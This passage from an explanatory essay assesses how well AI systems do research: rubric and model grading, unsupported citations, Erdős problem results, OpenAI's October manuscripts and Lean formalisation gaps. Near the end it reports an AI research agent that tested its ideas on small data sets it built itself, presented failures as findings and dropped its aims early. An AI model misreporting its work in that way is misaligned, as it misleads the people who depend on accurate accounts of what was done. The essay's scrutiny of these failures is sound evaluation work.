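Scoring lists make grading more consistent. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test, 262 physicians wrote the points that a good reply to each of 5,000 medical conversations should include or avoid. NIST's assessors graded relationship questions similarly in 2007, and the method can still reward coverage over good reasoning, as it could then. If the list for the interest-rate question gives a point each for inflation, wages, the bank's minutes and bond prices, an answer that mentions all four and draws a silly conclusion will score higher than one that explains convincingly why only wages matter this time. Longer answers also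 tend to score higher unless the list penalises padding.

Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers often use a second language model to grade answers. OpenAI found that its model agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Grading models tend to give higher scores to long answers and to writing that resembles their own, and they can miss a serious mistake several times in a row. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a mathematician, Q. Tang, who had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof and another OpenAI program, Codex, review it. OSVerify, a proof-checking tool built on language models, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof.

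The case shows that three reviews that find no problems may be little more reliable than one if the reviewers all miss the same kind of problem. It does not show that models make bad judges, since OSVerify also relies on models.

### False citations and the question of reliability

Readers can check a written answer through its citations if the citations are good, but early chatbots often invented them. In 2023 the librarian William Walters and the sociologist Esther Isabelle Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Programs that search the web have largely replaced this problem with another, in which the page exists but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. This is harder to notice because the reader has to read the page.

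In 2025, Stanford researchers measured how often cited sources supported AI models' medical answers, using an automatic checker called SourceCheckup whose results they compared with doctors' judgements. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the reader can't tell from the sources cited.

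Even a small error rate makes a long report likely to contain a mistake. If a program gets 98% of its statements right, and the errors are independent, a report with 40 statements has about a 45% chance of containing no errors. At 95%, the chance is 13%. An average score of 98% would be excellent in an exam, but a client who acts on the report would still need somebody to check it.

People dispute whether that counts as falling short of an expert. Enthusiasts reply that experts also make mistakes, take weeks and charge thousands of dollars, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect sources. They have a strong case on forecasting questions, because the scoring counts the errors of both experts and computers. Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus, also wants to know "whether we can trust AI forecasts" and at what point people can rely on them. Users can't tell from an average over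 hundreds of questions which of today's answers are bad.

A good specialist usually has some idea of when their own answers can be trusted. The World Cup experiment offers limited evidence of how programs compare. After each match, the four models reviewed their forecasts, and the share of wrong picks that a model attributed to its own error ranged from 36% to 86%. The models had made almost the same picks, so the difference can hardly come from the quality of the forecasts. It seems to reflect how readily each model attributes mistakes to itself, which is little help to someone deciding when to believe it.

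### Erdős problems

The forecasters in the earlier sections mostly predicted that computers would give answers some expert already knew. Answers to unsolved questions seemed much further off. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by about 2059.

The first claims that a system had met these forecasts were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers with the solutions, a useful search that the company mistook for a discovery. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

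Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. This claim was real, and mathematicians regarded the problem as historically significant. But outsiders couldn't tell how many problems the company had tried or what the attempts had cost.

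Epoch AI and Bloom built a test from 68 unsolved problems that Bloom thought were both difficult and important, about a tenth of those on his site. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The program has to write its proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

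Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These are all the problems it solved at least once:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

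The successes look cheap because the table leaves out the failures. Epoch spent more than $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The third column shows that Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts, so a single attempt is only a rough measure of what a program can do.

A score of 3% may also understate the program's mathematical ability, because the program has to find a proof and then translate it into Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the paper could cite. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

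### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model produced full or partial results for about 9% of the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

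Within a day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. The withdrawals reflect only the errors that people found in a day or so, and nobody can read hundreds of research papers that quickly, so three out of 722, or 0.4%, is not a reliable estimate of how many of the papers are wrong.

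About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Sutherland is mainly concerned about the rest, which had no such check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). He expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An earlier batch gives some support to both expectations. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the company's own review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after the papers were corrected.

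A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a mistake can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial or false one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean versions of 50 theorems from that leading journal. After the statements had been reviewed by hand, AI programs found mistakes in 11 of them. The paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had accepted 511 corrections by October 2026, or about one for every seven statements. Most of the statements in Epoch's test come from that collection.

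A related difficulty affected OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that the company published on 8 September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. A month after publication, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues showed that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

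Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the reasoning elsewhere. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results and could not understand the paper. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". Others were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, would get an instant Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. These reactions are compatible, since a theorem can be true and important even if nobody can learn from its proof.

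The survey respondents who expected machines to take until 2059 were probably wrong by about three decades. It is debatable whether the results would have got into the very best journals, and outsiders had checked only some of them by the end of November. But Bloom chose his 68 problems before anyone had solved them, Epoch ran Astra without human help, and a computer verified the proofs.

### Research without an answer key

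Kirgis and colleagues tested programs on unsolved questions that no proof checker can settle. They took the central questions of two AI research papers that the authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, they gave a program built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for use of the model, more money for experiments, and full access to the web. The program had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the program's paper as they would any other submission.

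They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The program had done all the engineering without help, and its early ideas were close to the authors' own. It then tested those ideas on small data sets it had put together itself and presented the failures as findings. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. Both runs used less than half of the money budgeted for the model.

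The program also had other AI tools review its drafts dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The program responded mostly by adding caveats to its existing findings rather than devising a better experiment.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a program had written them. The reviewers may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues concede this but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the verdict. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Newer models have since come out, including the one that solved Erdős problems, and the researchers plan to test some of them on more papers.

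The difference from mathematics seems to lie partly in how a system can tell that it has answered the question. A model working on an Erdős problem can submit a proof to the checker, learn that it fails, and try again until the budget runs out. In the NeurIPS experiment, the program had to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether it had enough, as an economist must when predicting that interest rates will rise.
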